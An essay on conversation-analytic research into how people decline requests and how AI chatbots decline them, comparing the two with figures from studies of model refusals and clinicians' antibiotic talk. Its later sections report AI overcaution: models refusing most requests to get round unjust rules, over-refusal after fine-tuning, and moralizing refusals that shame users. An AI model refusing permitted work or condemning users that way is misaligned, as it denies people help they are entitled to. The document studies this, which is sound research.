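# Conversation analysis of dispreferred responses and the design of AI non-compliance

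## How people decline a request

Conversation analysts study recordings of naturally occurring talk to find the practices by which people act and understand one another. Refusals are among the things they have described most closely. People usually grant a request at once and in a few words, but take longer to refuse one. They usually pause or say "um", express appreciation, soften the no and give a reason, and they often suggest an alternative.

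AI systems such as chatbots also decline requests, some because developers have trained them not to help and others because they lack the ability. The term non-compliance covers every response that does not deliver what the user asked for, whether the system refuses, steers the user elsewhere or supplies only a part. Human refusals are the obvious model for how these responses should read, but people disagree about whether they are a good one. Some think an AI should decline much as a considerate person would, while others think it should say no plainly, without padding. A third group would focus on giving partial help. A fourth argues that an AI is not a party to a conversation at all, so findings about human talk do not carry over. All four views rely on some picture of how people refuse, and the conversation analysts' picture is more specific, and in places odder, than the everyday one.

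### What counts as evidence

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson started conversation analysis within sociology in the 1960s. Goodwin and Heritage (1990) recount in *Conversation Analysis* that few scholars at the time thought ordinary talk worth studying closely. Noam Chomsky had persuaded linguists that actual speech was too poor a sample of people's knowledge of their language, so they studied sentences they made up. The dominant school of sociology explained cooperation by the values people had absorbed and ignored the details of interaction. Sacks and his colleagues recorded people talking and found order in what others had dismissed as noise, such as the places where speakers overlap or correct themselves.

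That history helps explain the field's strictness about data. Goodwin and Heritage object to role plays, experiments and invented dialogue because these narrow what people do and make it less authentic. They want audio recordings, or video where the people can see each other, because notes taken on the spot lose the details. The transcripts look fussy to a newcomer because they mark in-breaths, laughter, stretched vowels and the length of silences in tenths of a second, any of which may matter to the people talking.

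Analysts determine what a turn was doing by looking at how the next speaker treated it, not by asking the person who said it. *Adjacency pair* (Eilittä and Vatanen, 2025) explains this method, usually called the next-turn proof procedure. *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017) includes a recorded example in which a woman asks her visiting nephew whether he wants a cup of coffee or something. Grammatically, she is asking what he wants, but he treats the question as an offer and accepts it, saying he would "absolutely love" one.

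Evidence of this kind supports claims about the norms people hold one another to, but it is weaker support for claims about how often people do something. Goodwin and Heritage say outright that they are not describing statistical regularities. When a conversation analyst reports that refusals come with reasons, the analyst means that the people involved treat a reason as missing when none is given, not that some high percentage of refusals include one.

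### Requests and their answers

The basic unit of analysis is the adjacency pair, two turns by different speakers in which the first makes the second expected. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and a request for either a grant or a refusal. The second turn can be an action rather than words. In one recording that Eilittä and Vatanen reproduce, a woman at the table asks Alex for the pepper, and Alex puts it in front of her.

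A norm links the two halves of a pair, and it is easiest to see when someone breaks it. Many things fail to happen after any turn, but when a question gets no answer, the lack of one is itself an event. Schegloff calls such an answer "officially absent", a phrase that Turowetz (2023) takes up in *Conditional relevance*. People act on the absence. For example, a child in Eilittä and Vatanen's material calls out to his father three times, and reaches for his neck, before the father answers. A person can also abandon a pair halfway by storming out of the room, as Schegloff (2012) remarks in *Post-expansion*, but the unfinished pair is a large part of what makes the exit abrupt.

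People who cannot give an expected answer tend to show that they know one was expected. In an exchange that Turowetz takes from John Heritage, one speaker asks whether a train goes onto the boat. The other says she has "no idea" and adds, "She hasn't said." She explains why she doesn't know, though nobody asked, because the question called for an answer.

A refusal, unlike a silence, completes the pair of request and response. It also has an advantage over "I don't know", because Turowetz cites work by Tanya Stivers and Jeffrey Robinson in which people treat responses that leave a question unanswered as worse than answers, since they don't move the activity forward. But people notice a refusal more than a grant. *Whatever happened to preference organisation?* (2000) explains this difference with the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's phrase "seen but unnoticed", which describes the expected action.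 The alternative is noticed and needs explaining, and in some cases it also exposes the speaker to a sanction. For example, people at the table would wonder why Alex refused to pass the pepper, but not why Alex passed it.

### "Preference" in the technical sense

Conversation analysts call this imbalance preference organization: people deliver one type of response quickly and plainly, and the alternative late and with padding. The word "preference" can be misleading. According to Pillet-Shore (2023), in *Preference*, most analysts use it for public, highly conventional conduct and not for private wishes. A woman who dreads her neighbour's coffee mornings still gives a preferred response if she accepts an invitation instantly and warmly. If she would love to go but declines because she has to see the dentist, her refusal is a dispreferred response.

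A dispreferred response is one that does not advance the action begun in the first turn, such as declining a request. Analysts also use "preferred" and "dispreferred" to describe how a speaker builds the turn, so a quick, plain turn has a preferred design and a slow, padded one has a dispreferred design. Usually action and design match, and people hear extra meaning when they do not. Pillet-Shore notes that an acceptance after a long pause can sound reluctant, and a quick refusal with no softening or reason can sound rude.

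AI developers use the word "preference" differently from conversation analysts. They collect preference data by showing people two or more responses to the same prompt and asking which is better, then train a model on the choices. These data record what raters liked, which is close to the everyday meaning of "preference". In conversation analysis, a chatbot's refusal is a dispreferred response by definition, even if every rater picks it over the response that complied. Preference organization also does not determine which wording of a refusal raters would choose, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

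### The parts of a refusal

The classic descriptions come from Anita Pomerantz's 1984 study of how people agree and disagree with opinions, a book Heritage published the same year, and Schegloff's textbook *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007). Heritage's best-known examples, which Pillet-Shore goes through in detail, involve two women, Bella and Ann. In one, Bella suggests that Ann come and see her sometime, and Ann says "I would like to" just before Bella finishes. In the other, Bella invites Ann over for a cup of coffee that same morning, and Ann declines in a single turn, given here in slightly simplified spelling:

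| Part of the turn | What Ann says |
|---|---|
| Delay | (an in-breath and a breath of laughter) |
| Preface | "Well" |
| Appreciation | "that's awfully sweet of yuh" |
| Softened refusal | "I don't think I can make it this morning" |
| Further delay | (an in-breath, "uhm", half a second of silence) |
| Account | "I'm running an ad in the paper" … "I have to stay near the phone" |

The delay gives the other person time. Somebody who has just asked for something and hears no reply can guess what is coming and change the question before the no arrives. Sacks had a neat case of this. One speaker asks another, "Can you walk?", and gets four-tenths of a second of silence. The speaker then tries again with, roughly, "Would it be too hard for you?" A person who cannot walk can now agree instead of disagreeing. Since acceptances come early and refusals late, the acceptances nearly always get said,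 while some of the refusals never have to be. Pomerantz and Heritage (2012), in *Preference*, their chapter for *The Handbook of Conversation Analysis*, treat this as a principle that people in a culture share: "If possible, minimize stated rejections of requests." (Later researchers, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) among them, have put numbers on the delay.)

"Well" at the start of a turn signals that a less than straightforward response is coming. Ann then shows appreciation for Bella's invitation before turning it down. Token agreement plays the same role in disagreements, where Pomerantz's speakers often say "yeah" before "but". Both practices delay the negative part of the turn. Sacks noticed that people place a yes right next to the question it answers and tend to put a no towards the end of the turn. In one of his examples, a speaker who is asked "Are you coming down early?" starts with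 "well", lists all the things they have to do first, says "I don't know", and only then says "probably won't be too early".

When Ann finally declines, she says "I don't think I can". The first half sounds like doubt but, as Pillet-Shore observes, leaves no room for negotiation. The second half presents the obstacle as an inability, so her reply doesn't reveal whether she would rather stay at home.

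People can soften a refusal so much that they never state it. Schegloff's example is a phone call in which Donny tells Marcia that his car has stalled. He says where he is, that he has to open up the bank, and where the bank is. He pauses after almost every piece of this, giving Marcia a chance to offer help, but he never asks for it. Marcia replies that she knows what he wants and that she would do it, except that she has to leave in about five minutes. She never says no, but Donny understands that she is refusing and says he will have to call somebody else. The call also shows that requests are dispreferred too. People put off a request in the hope of an offer, much as they put off a refusal in the hope that the other person will withdraw the request.

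Ann ends her turn with an account, a reason for conduct that would otherwise look like a failure to do what was expected. She has an advertisement in the paper and must stay by the phone, which meant staying at home before mobile phones. Heritage found that most accounts in refusals are also no-fault accounts, which attribute the refusal to circumstances or inability so that neither party is at fault. When Ann accepted the earlier invitation, she gave no reason, and Bella did not look for one.

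Ann's turn doesn't offer an alternative, which is a common component of refusals. CARLA's *Refusals*, a guide by a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, lists several forms of alternative, from "Why don't you ask someone else?" to a promise to do the thing next time. An alternative matters more after a request than after an invitation to coffee, because the person asking usually has a problem to solve, and a refuser who can suggest another solution still helps with it.

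### A friend and a doctor's note

Suppose a man misses a day of work without being ill, and his employer wants a doctor's note. He fills in a diagnosis on a blank form and asks a friend to sign it as the doctor. A willing friend would say, "Sure, give it here." An unwilling one might pause and then say, "Oh, um, well, I'd love to get you out of this, but I don't think I can. I'm still on probation at work, and if it ever came out I'd be finished. Couldn't you just ask them to take it as unpaid leave?"

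This reply is invented, so it would not count as evidence by Goodwin and Heritage's standards, but its parts follow the order usually found in recordings. The friend delays, prefaces the turn with "well", says something warm, declines with "I don't think I can", gives a reason and proposes an alternative. The man could have made this easier for both of them by starting with what Schegloff calls a pre-sequence, a preliminary exchange that speakers often use to find out whether a request or invitation will succeed before they commit themselves to it. The standard example is asking "What are you doing?" before "want a drink?", and "you're good at signatures, aren't you?" might work here. If the friend had answered "why?" in a wary tone, the man could have dropped the subject before making the request, and the friend would not have had to refuse.

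The friend gives a good no-fault account by blaming the probation, but leaves out what many people would regard as the main objection, that the note would be a forgery. If the friend thinks forging it would be wrong, the polite reply hides that. CARLA's list includes the franker kind of refusal under statements of principle, with the example "I never do business with friends." A statement of principle is harder on the person who asked, because "I don't fake documents" implies that he was at fault for making the request.

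Analysts drew the no-fault pattern mostly from innocent cases, such as Bella's invitation and Donny's need for a lift. These cases are less informative about how people refuse requests they think improper, which is a somewhat different question. That gap matters for AI systems because many of the requests developers want them to refuse are improper.

### When disagreeing is the easy answer

Pomerantz found that people treat agreement as the preferred response to an opinion about some third thing, such as the weather, but treat disagreement as the preferred response when speakers criticize themselves. One of her speakers says, laughing, that she never was a great bridge player. Her friend answers, "Well I think you've always been real good." Agreeing would have been an insult. Yet the friend takes an audible breath and begins with "well", just as Ann did, so even this welcome disagreement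 has some of the marks of an unwelcome response.

Accepting a compliment means agreeing with the person who gave it, but it also means praising oneself. A man whose friend tells him he is looking sharp says "Well thanks" with a laugh, which accepts the compliment without repeating it. People generally treat acceptance as the preferred response to an offer, but a guest has reason to hesitate when the host offers the last piece of pie and has not yet had any.

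The wording of a question can also favor one answer. The "yet" in "Did they get rid of him yet?" favors a no, and in a recording of a similar question the no comes promptly. The wording of a request can therefore favor a different answer from the request itself. If the man with the form says "You couldn't sign this for me, could you?", a friend who answers "no, I couldn't" agrees with the wording but refuses the request.

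Cases like these partly motivate a long-running objection from Jack Bilmes. In *The concept of preference in conversation analysis* (1988), he argued that analysts treat preference as one concept when it has become "an assemblage of loosely related concepts", some of which do not fit together. He partly blamed the word itself, because analysts slide between its technical and everyday meanings. In *Preference and the conversation analytic endeavor* (2014), he criticized the supposed preference for agreement. He argued that it depends on context and has so many exceptions that an average across contexts would be uninformative, even if someone could calculate it. His main example is accusation, since a person who hears "you took my keys" is hardly under pressure to agree. Bilmes wants analysts to study how people produce meaning instead of generalizing about what they normally do. Pillet-Shore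 describes his position as a minority one.

Researchers who defend the concept of preference accept much of the criticism of it. Pomerantz and Heritage warn that researchers have applied the term to disparate phenomena, and ask each new study to specify which one it means. Pillet-Shore distinguishes between preference as which action moves things forward and preference as how speakers design their turns, and mentions proposals to replace the categories of preferred and dispreferred with a scale. She also repeats Pomerantz and Heritage's caution that cultural groups seem to weigh the various principles differently. Some evidence suggests that the core pattern holds across languages. In all ten languages that Stivers and colleagues studied, confirming answers to yes/no questions were more common than disconfirming ones, and disconfirming answers came later.

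Bilmes's objection weakens broad statements such as "people prefer agreement" much more than it weakens the description of Ann's turn, or of refusals built like it, because that description names particular features that anyone can check against a recording. The practical lesson for AI designers is to keep the senses of "dispreferred" apart. Any refusal by a chatbot is dispreferred as an action, since it blocks what the user was trying to do. Designers can still choose whether to give it the dispreferred design, with a delay, softening and a reason.

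### Accounts, insert sequences and repair

Scott and Lyman's *Accounts* (1968) brought the term "account" into sociology for what people say to explain unexpected or improper conduct. A person who gives an account when refusing also acknowledges that the other person had some claim to a yes. Even a vague account can do this. In CARLA's model dialogue, a boss asks an employee to stay until nine, and the only reason the employee gives is "I have plans." A specific account is riskier than a vague one because the other person may try to remove the obstacle. If the friend's only objection is being on probation, the man with the form can promise that nobody will ever find out who signed it. It is harder to say what account an AI system could truthfully give, because it has no personal circumstances like these to cite.

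An insert sequence is a question and answer that comes between a request and its response, often to settle something the response depends on. The person who has to respond starts it, as Marrese (2023) notes in *Insert expansion (sequence)*, and both parties then work the matter out before the response comes. In *Sequences Text 3 answer*, an annotated transcript of a call to the police, the caller asks for help and the dispatcher asks "what's the trouble sir" before deciding what to do. The friend with the pen might likewise ask who is going to read the note, or whether the man was really ill. After asking, the friend can still either agree or decline. If the man was ill and only lost the real note, the friend can suggest ringing the surgery for a copy, which removes the awkward part of the request. Schegloff observes that many insert sequences, though by no means all, have to do with preference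 in this way.

Other inserted questions arise because the listener did not hear or follow what the speaker said. Repair refers to the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The same police dispatcher says "what sir?" and then checks the street name twice before getting to the caller's problem. Goodwin and Heritage describe repair as a "self-righting" mechanism that lets talk continue despite constant small failures. Here too people have a preference, which is to let speakers correct themselves where they can. A repair question can also show reluctance. "Sign it as who?" may be an honest request for clarification, but it delays the answer as a silence would and prompts the man to reconsider his request, which he may well withdraw.

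### Face, the other explanation

Linguists who study politeness explain much the same behaviour through face, the public self-image that people claim and protect in dealing with others. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who taught both Sacks and Schegloff as graduate students, so the two traditions are closely related. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, which builds on Goffman's idea, many ordinary acts threaten somebody's face. A refusal is one of them because it can suggest that the refuser thinks little of the request or of the person making it. Padding the refusal with regrets and reasons reduces this threat. According to CARLA, it is meant to reassure the other person that the refuser still approves of them and would have said yes if circumstances had allowed.

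Brown and Levinson also predict how much padding a refusal will contain. The weight of a face-threatening act is the sum of three things: the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. In CARLA's dialogue, an employee refusing a boss says "I'd really like to", "I can't", "I'm sorry" and "I have plans", then repeats that staying is impossible. The theory predicts a shorter refusal if a close friend had asked the same favour. Conversation analysts make no such prediction, and would want a recording of each refusal to see what the boss or the friend did next.

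The two traditions also differ in their evidence. CARLA takes its list of refusal strategies from a 1990 study by Leslie Beebe and colleagues, who collected refusals with a written questionnaire. This method captures what people believe they would say and makes groups easy to compare, but it cannot record half a second of silence. Experiments can recover some of what a questionnaire misses. In *Preference Organization and Reply Comprehension*, Holtgraves (2000) tested how a "well" at the start of a reply affects the listener, on the theory that such markers signal a concern with face and so make an unwelcome meaning easier to recognize.

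Many conversation analysts accept the concept of face. Heritage wrote that talk is organized with a bias towards solidarity and away from conflict, and Pillet-Shore ties all of preference organization to the protection of face. Others prefer to claim only what they can observe in recordings, which is that people hold one another accountable for their answers.

The two explanations have nearly the same implications when one friend refuses another's request for a forged note, but they differ when a chatbot refuses a user. If padding protects face, a chatbot needs it only to the extent that a refusal from a chatbot can hurt the user's self-image, since the chatbot has no face of its own to lose. If people expect padding whenever a request is refused, a bare no may seem incomplete even to a user who doesn't feel slighted.

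## How AI systems decline requests today

Bare refusals used to be common among chatbots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turned down most harmful requests with some version of "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Most newer models refuse in the first few words, then explain what is wrong with the request and offer to do something else. People also give reasons and alternatives, so the newer replies are closer to Ann's way of declining coffee than the old ones were, although the order and the reasons are different.

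*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It bases its classification of AI refusals on research into how people refuse, most of it in the politeness tradition, whereas most earlier schemes started from safety categories, such as the type of harm involved.

### Sorting 3,200 replies

Li and colleagues compiled 200 harmful prompts, 132 from a test set called SORRY-Bench and 68 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, from defamation to violent crime. The team tested 12 models, four of them also in a reasoning mode that works through a problem before answering, which made 16 versions in all. Sending every prompt to each version produced 3,200 replies.

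The coding scheme has three layers. The first records whether a reply complies fully, partly or not at all. Coders judge this by what the model delivers, regardless of what it says it will or won't do. A chatbot that says it can't help with a fake doctor's note but then writes one has complied. One that instead writes an honest email to the employer has not complied, even if the email is useful.

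The second layer applies only to non-compliant replies and records the main reason given. The reason can be a lack of ability, the developer's rules, or ethics, which includes harm and illegality. A reply with no reason is a "bare" refusal, and "As an AI" does not count as a reason by itself. The third layer covers the wording. A refusal is explicit if it directly negates the request ("I can't help with that") and implicit if the user has to infer it. Coders also look for eleven accompanying features, including apologies, hedges and expressions of empathy.

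Two of the researchers coded 100 replies separately and agreed on every action and every reason. They then had another model, GPT-5.5, code the full set. Its labels matched the human ones for 95 of the 100 actions and 72 of the 77 reasons. It was less reliable at judging whether a reply delivered a substitute and whether it recommended a morally better course, so the figures for those two features are rougher. When the team repeated the exercise in August with 13 of the models and a partly new set of prompts, the rates of the features changed by only about three percentage points on average.

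### What the refusals contain

The models did not comply in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17%, and complied partly in 4%. In the other 2%, the provider's safety filter blocked the reply, so a user would have received nothing from the model. Li and colleagues describe this as a maximally bare refusal, but a conversation analyst might call it a silence, because no one answered or declined the request. The models refused 95% of requests involving violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialized advice on subjects such as medicine or law.

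Of the refusals that the models put into words, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. More than three quarters therefore contained an account, but most of these accounts were ethical reasons, which usually put the fault with the person who asked. People usually give no-fault accounts when they decline. The nearest equivalents here are inability and perhaps policy, which together make up 7% of the refusals.

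The ethical category covers both "That could hurt someone" and "that is a disgusting thing to ask". The scheme has a separate label, negative stance, for replies that explicitly describe the request as wrong. In 13 of the 16 models, between 55% and 91% of refusals had this label. For GPT-5.3, released in early 2026, 87% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 61% took a negative stance, so at least a quarter gave an ethical reason without explicitly calling the request wrong.

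Ninety percent of the refusals were worded explicitly, and none of the 16 models in the main study hedged. One of the coding manual's examples of a hedge is "Hmmm, I don't think I can do this", which is almost what Ann told Bella. An older open model, Vicuna-7B, produced a similar phrase, "I'm not sure I can answer it", in one of the examples that the team used to instruct the judge.

Text has no half-second silences to measure, but a writer can still delay a refusal by putting other material first. Only 3% of the models' refusals began with a preface, meaning an explanation or other lead-in specific to the request.

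The models offered another topic or task in 55% of refusals and delivered a substitute in 39%, such as steps for securing one's own account in place of instructions for breaking into someone else's. Delivering a substitute is also an aim of safe completion, a training approach that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits. The balance varied by developer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro delivered a substitute in 67% of its refusals and merely offered something else in 13%, whereas GPT-5.3 made an offer in 85% and delivered a substitute in 39%. The coding does not cover the quality of the substitutes.

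If the man with the blank form had asked a chatbot to write the doctor's note, a reply built from the most common features might read: "I can't help create a fake doctor's note. That would be forgery, and you could lose your job. I can help you write an honest message to your manager about the day you missed." The second sentence contains the objection that the friend left out.

### The decline of the apology

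OpenAI and Anthropic models have nearly stopped apologizing when they refuse. According to Li and colleagues, the two companies' models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from 2025, did so in 40%. By early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%.

The trend does not hold for every developer. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B apologized in 61% of its refusals and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 25%. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which are among the oldest in the main comparison, never apologized. They mostly gave bare refusals such as "I can't fulfill that request", so a missing apology does not by itself indicate a newer or more elaborate style.

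OpenAI's refusals changed in other ways along with the apology. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, took a negative stance in 4% and offered an alternative in 4%. GPT-5.3 left out the reason in only 9%. Users it refuses are much more likely than before to learn why and to be offered an alternative, but also more likely to be told that the request was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, by contrast, was already strongly judgemental in 2024, and it also apologized.

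Zappavigna (2025) examines that combination of apology and judgement in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*. She analysed the evaluative language in chatbot refusals and found that they tended to open with an apology and then moralize, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". The two parts conflict, because apologizing for a refusal implies having let the other person down, while a moral objection implies that the other person should not have asked. In the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues tested, the opening apology has almost disappeared, but the moral objection remains, appearing in 61% of refusals by GPT-5.3 and 82% by Claude Opus 4.6.

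Nobody outside the companies knows whether they meant to remove the apology. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have been a deliberate choice to make refusals more decisive, or a side effect of training for something else. Developers do pay attention to tone. In the release announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promises fewer "moralizing preambles", although this refers to text before an answer, not the wording of refusals.

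### Judgement and concern

Moral language makes some sense when a user wants help with a violent crime, but it is harder to defend when the user is thinking about suicide. Li and colleagues found that replies about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and the least condemnation of any group, but about 40% of those refusals still took a negative stance. People who harm themselves often already feel shame, and British clinical guidance asks professionals to be non-judgemental with them.

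Two of the team's coding examples, both from older models, show the difference. When a user wrote about never waking up, Llama-2-7B-Chat said it would not be "safe or ethical" to help, then urged the user to seek support. A Mistral model, asked a similar question, said it was sorry to hear that the user was struggling and gave details of a helpline. It gave no harmful information but never stated a refusal, much as Marcia never told Donny that she would not help him.

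Expressions of concern can also imply a judgement. When a user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and added that anyone having thoughts about harming others should speak to a mental health professional. Li and colleagues code this reply as empathy, but they argue that replies like it treat a harmful request as a symptom, which can insult the user as much as open disapproval. The criticism is fair when only the request suggests an illness, and a crime novelist would probably find the advice absurd. It is weaker for another of their examples, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave a user looking for child sexual abuse material the number of a confidential helpline. That reply also implies a diagnosis, but if the diagnosis is right, the user may need the number.

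Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their coding cannot show whether users feel insulted. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked users about refusals, though only in mental health support. One woman said she felt shame when a chatbot told her she was "bringing up something inappropriate". She preferred the companion app Replika's "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", a no-fault account of the kind that hardly appears in Li's data. The evidence is thin, since the team interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals, and only 13 of the 32 users it surveyed had received a refusal while seeking support.

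Models seem to moralize more about subjects perceived as risky than about subjects people disagree on. In *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, de Keulenaar (2025) put 526 controversial questions from Reddit to eight older models. The models tended to answer with refusals or normative language when a question scored high for risk on a moderation scale. Their tone was less consistent when a question was highly controversial.

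### Requests that are not plainly harmful

All 200 of Li's prompts were harmful, but models have other reasons not to do what a user asks. Most research on refusals dealt with unsafe requests when Brahman, Kumar and colleagues added four more kinds in *The Art of Saying No* (2024): incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing. A user might ask a chatbot to check a sick note without attaching it, to drop the note off at the office, to say for certain whether the boss will believe it, or to describe its own last bout of flu. None of these requests is dangerous, but a chatbot would have to make something up to comply with any of them.

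In 2024, Brahman and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts to test whether models decline requests when they should, and found that GPT-4 wrongly complied with as many as 30% in some categories. Directly fine-tuning models to decline made them refuse too much and weakened their general abilities. Training only a small set of added parameters struck a better balance between declining when appropriate and preserving those abilities.

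Inability accounts for 1% of the reasons for refusal in Li's figures, which come from a set of harmful prompts, where ability is rarely the issue. The share would presumably be much higher among requests to deliver a letter or recall an illness, and those refusals might well be less judgemental.

AI systems also decline requests to break rules that may not deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 generated cases, most of which involved a rule that was unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In one case, the user is a journalist under an authoritarian censor. The models declined 75.4% of the requests to get round such rules and about 96% when the rule was fair, so they distinguished only slightly between the two. When the cases that called for dangerous knowledge were removed, the refusal rate was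 still almost 60%.

Pattison and colleagues separated hard refusals from deflections, in which a model offers sympathy, general information or legal channels but the user still cannot do what they asked. They also recorded whether each reply considered the case against the rule, and more than half of the refusals did. The true share is probably lower, because the AI judge credited models with this more readily than human reviewers did. Some of these replies presumably read like the "yeah, but" that Pomerantz found in disagreements, except that the concession is about whether the rule is fair.

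The doctor's note would not have qualified for this study, which excluded cases involving forgery because a model has a separate reason to refuse those. The man's complaint about the rule might be reasonable if his employer demanded a note for a single day's illness and no doctor would issue one, but the signature would still be forged.

### The two patterns side by side

These refusals are hard to compare with human ones because Li and colleagues used requests that many people would refuse sharply, rather than the invitations and small favours of the classic recordings, and did not collect human replies to the same 200 prompts. Few people would express appreciation to a stranger who asked for help paralysing someone, so some of the contrast must come from the requests and not from the models. The comparison also leaves out newer models. The most recent ones it covers date from early 2026,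 and the team used a later OpenAI model as its judge.

The AI column below gives the rates that Li and colleagues found among refusals of harmful requests.

| Feature | People declining everyday requests and invitations | AI models declining harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the no | Late, after a pause, "well" or other material | Usually first; a preface in 3% |
| Directness | Often softened, sometimes never stated | Explicit in 90%; no hedges |
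| Appreciation or agreement | Common before the no | 8% or less in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7 (25%) |
| Apology | Common | 0–4% in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models; about 60% in Qwen3-32B |
| Reason | Expected, and usually no-fault | Ethical in 70%, none in 23%, policy in 6%, inability in 1% |
| Criticism of the request | Unusual in the classic recordings | 55–91% in 13 of the 16 models |
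| Alternative | Common | Another topic or task offered in 55%; a substitute delivered in 39% |

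## The case for declining as people do

Some people think an AI should decline much as a considerate person would, and they regard most differences between human and chatbot refusals as faults to correct. They argue that most requests belong to some larger activity, such as a friendship, a job or a course of treatment, and that a good human refusal withholds one thing while the activity carries on. When Ann declined Bella's offer of coffee, for example, her thanks and her reason made it clear that only that morning was the problem, so Bella could ask again another day.

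People have spent their lives hearing refusals from other people, and they have no separate habits for interpreting a machine's sentences. Jackson and Williams argue in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* that people naturally see robots as social and moral agents once the robots have language and social behaviour. If the same is true of chatbots, users will find a flat no as rude from a chatbot as from a colleague, whatever the developers intended.

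The way friends and neighbours turn each other down is weak evidence for this view, because a chatbot is neither. Professionals who have to turn people down as part of their job are a closer match, and researchers have filmed in detail how doctors decline to prescribe antibiotics.

### Doctors who do not prescribe

Most coughs and colds in children are viral, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Prescribing them anyway breeds resistant bacteria, but many parents hope for a prescription. The doctor has to withhold the drug and still keep the parent's cooperation, since the parent will be looking after the child at home.

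In *Non-antibiotic treatment recommendations*, Stivers (2005) analysed 309 filmed visits in which American paediatricians recommended something other than antibiotics. In 252 visits the doctor first recommended a treatment ("I'm gonna give her some cough medicine"), and in 29 the doctor first recommended against one ("She doesn't need any antibiotics").

A recommendation calls for acceptance, much as an invitation does. The doctors treated even a short silence from the parent as the start of a disagreement. Some parents went further and questioned or challenged the plan, which Stivers calls active resistance. One father began with "well" and explained at length that antibiotics had cured him of a similar illness.

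Parents resisted more often when the doctor recommended against a treatment. Stivers thinks they wanted something to do next, and her best evidence is their requests. A mother whose doctor had ruled out an antibiotic asked about Tylenol, a nonprescription medicine she could give at home. Vague advice also caused trouble. When a doctor recommended medicine for a girl's stuffy nose and cough without naming any, her mother asked, "just over the counter?" He offered to "check off my favorites for you", and she accepted the specific plan that followed. Another doctor suggested "just" Robitussin, a cough syrup, and the mother objected that her daughter was uncomfortable and needed something more. Playing down the treatment can imply that the parent had no good reason to bring the child in.

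Stivers worked case by case. Mangione-Smith, Elliott and colleagues (2006), in *Ruling Out the Need for Antibiotics*, did the counting, using recordings from the same project. They found that 16% of parents whose doctor proposed something other than antibiotics questioned the plan (52 of 325). After adjustment for other factors, the share was 41.4% when the doctor ruled antibiotics out and 17.4% when the doctor did not. (The adjusted figures leave out African American parents, none of whom questioned the plan.)

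Doctors were 20 percentage points more likely to believe that a parent expected antibiotics if the parent had questioned the plan. They prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 33.7% of viral cases when they believed this, and in 2% when they did not. Yet parents who questioned the plan were no more likely to have come expecting antibiotics. A poorly phrased refusal could therefore start a negotiation that the parent never intended, and the doctor might then give in.

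### Whether to start with what will be done

Stivers advised doctors to say first what they would do for the child and then mention antibiotics. She offered this as a hypothesis for others to test. The 2006 figures from Mangione-Smith and colleagues count against it, because ruling out antibiotics made questions more likely whether the doctor did so before or after giving positive advice.

Telling parents both how to relieve a child's symptoms and that antibiotics won't help may matter more than which comes first. *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children*, by Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues, reports on 794 visits for viral infections in the Seattle area. Compared with visits in which the doctor gave neither kind of advice, the risk of an antibiotic prescription was 52% lower when the doctor only suggested ways to relieve the symptoms,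 and 85% lower when the doctor also said that antibiotics wouldn't help. Parents who heard both were 16% more likely than those who heard neither to give the visit the highest rating. Ruling out antibiotics without suggesting anything else had no clear effect on prescribing or ratings, though few doctors did it.

The 85% probably overstates the effect of the wording. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in only 42 of these visits, and a doctor who has just told a parent that antibiotics won't help is unlikely to prescribe them. The team also relied on parents' reports of what the doctor had said, so it could not check the order of events.

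A randomized trial gives firmer evidence that doctors can change, but not that their wording changes the outcome. In *Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care for Respiratory Illness*, Kronman, Gerber and colleagues (2020) gave 57 clinicians online training in these ways of talking, along with guidance on prescribing and regular reports on their own prescribing rates. Over 72,723 visits, the probability of a prescription fell by 7% overall and by 40% for viral illnesses. However, 14 of the clinicians watched none of the training, and viral prescribing fell by a similar amount in the less engaged group that included them, so the reports may have caused much of the drop.

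Doctors can also prepare a parent for a refusal. Some comment as they examine the child, saying "No ear infection" while looking in an ear. Mangione-Smith (2002) suggested that such remarks help doctors resist pressure, and found that they did not make visits significantly longer. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that Stivers now recommends mentioning early in the visit that the illness is probably viral. Few doctors did this, but those who did prescribed antibiotics in 33% of cases, compared with 59% for those who did not. This foreshadowing gives the parent time to adjust, as Ann's pause did for Bella, and is more informative than a pause.

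A recording in *Antibiotic Prescribing and Doctor-Patient Communication During Consultations for Respiratory Tract Infections*, a study of an out-of-hours service, contains most of the parts of an everyday refusal. The doctor says there is "no indication for antibiotics" only after telling the patient that everything looks good, adding "sorry, that's very frustrating", and explaining that these things can take two weeks. The doctor then gives a reason, that it is better for the body to overcome the illness by itself, and advises the patient to rinse the nose and use a spray, and the patient keeps saying yes.

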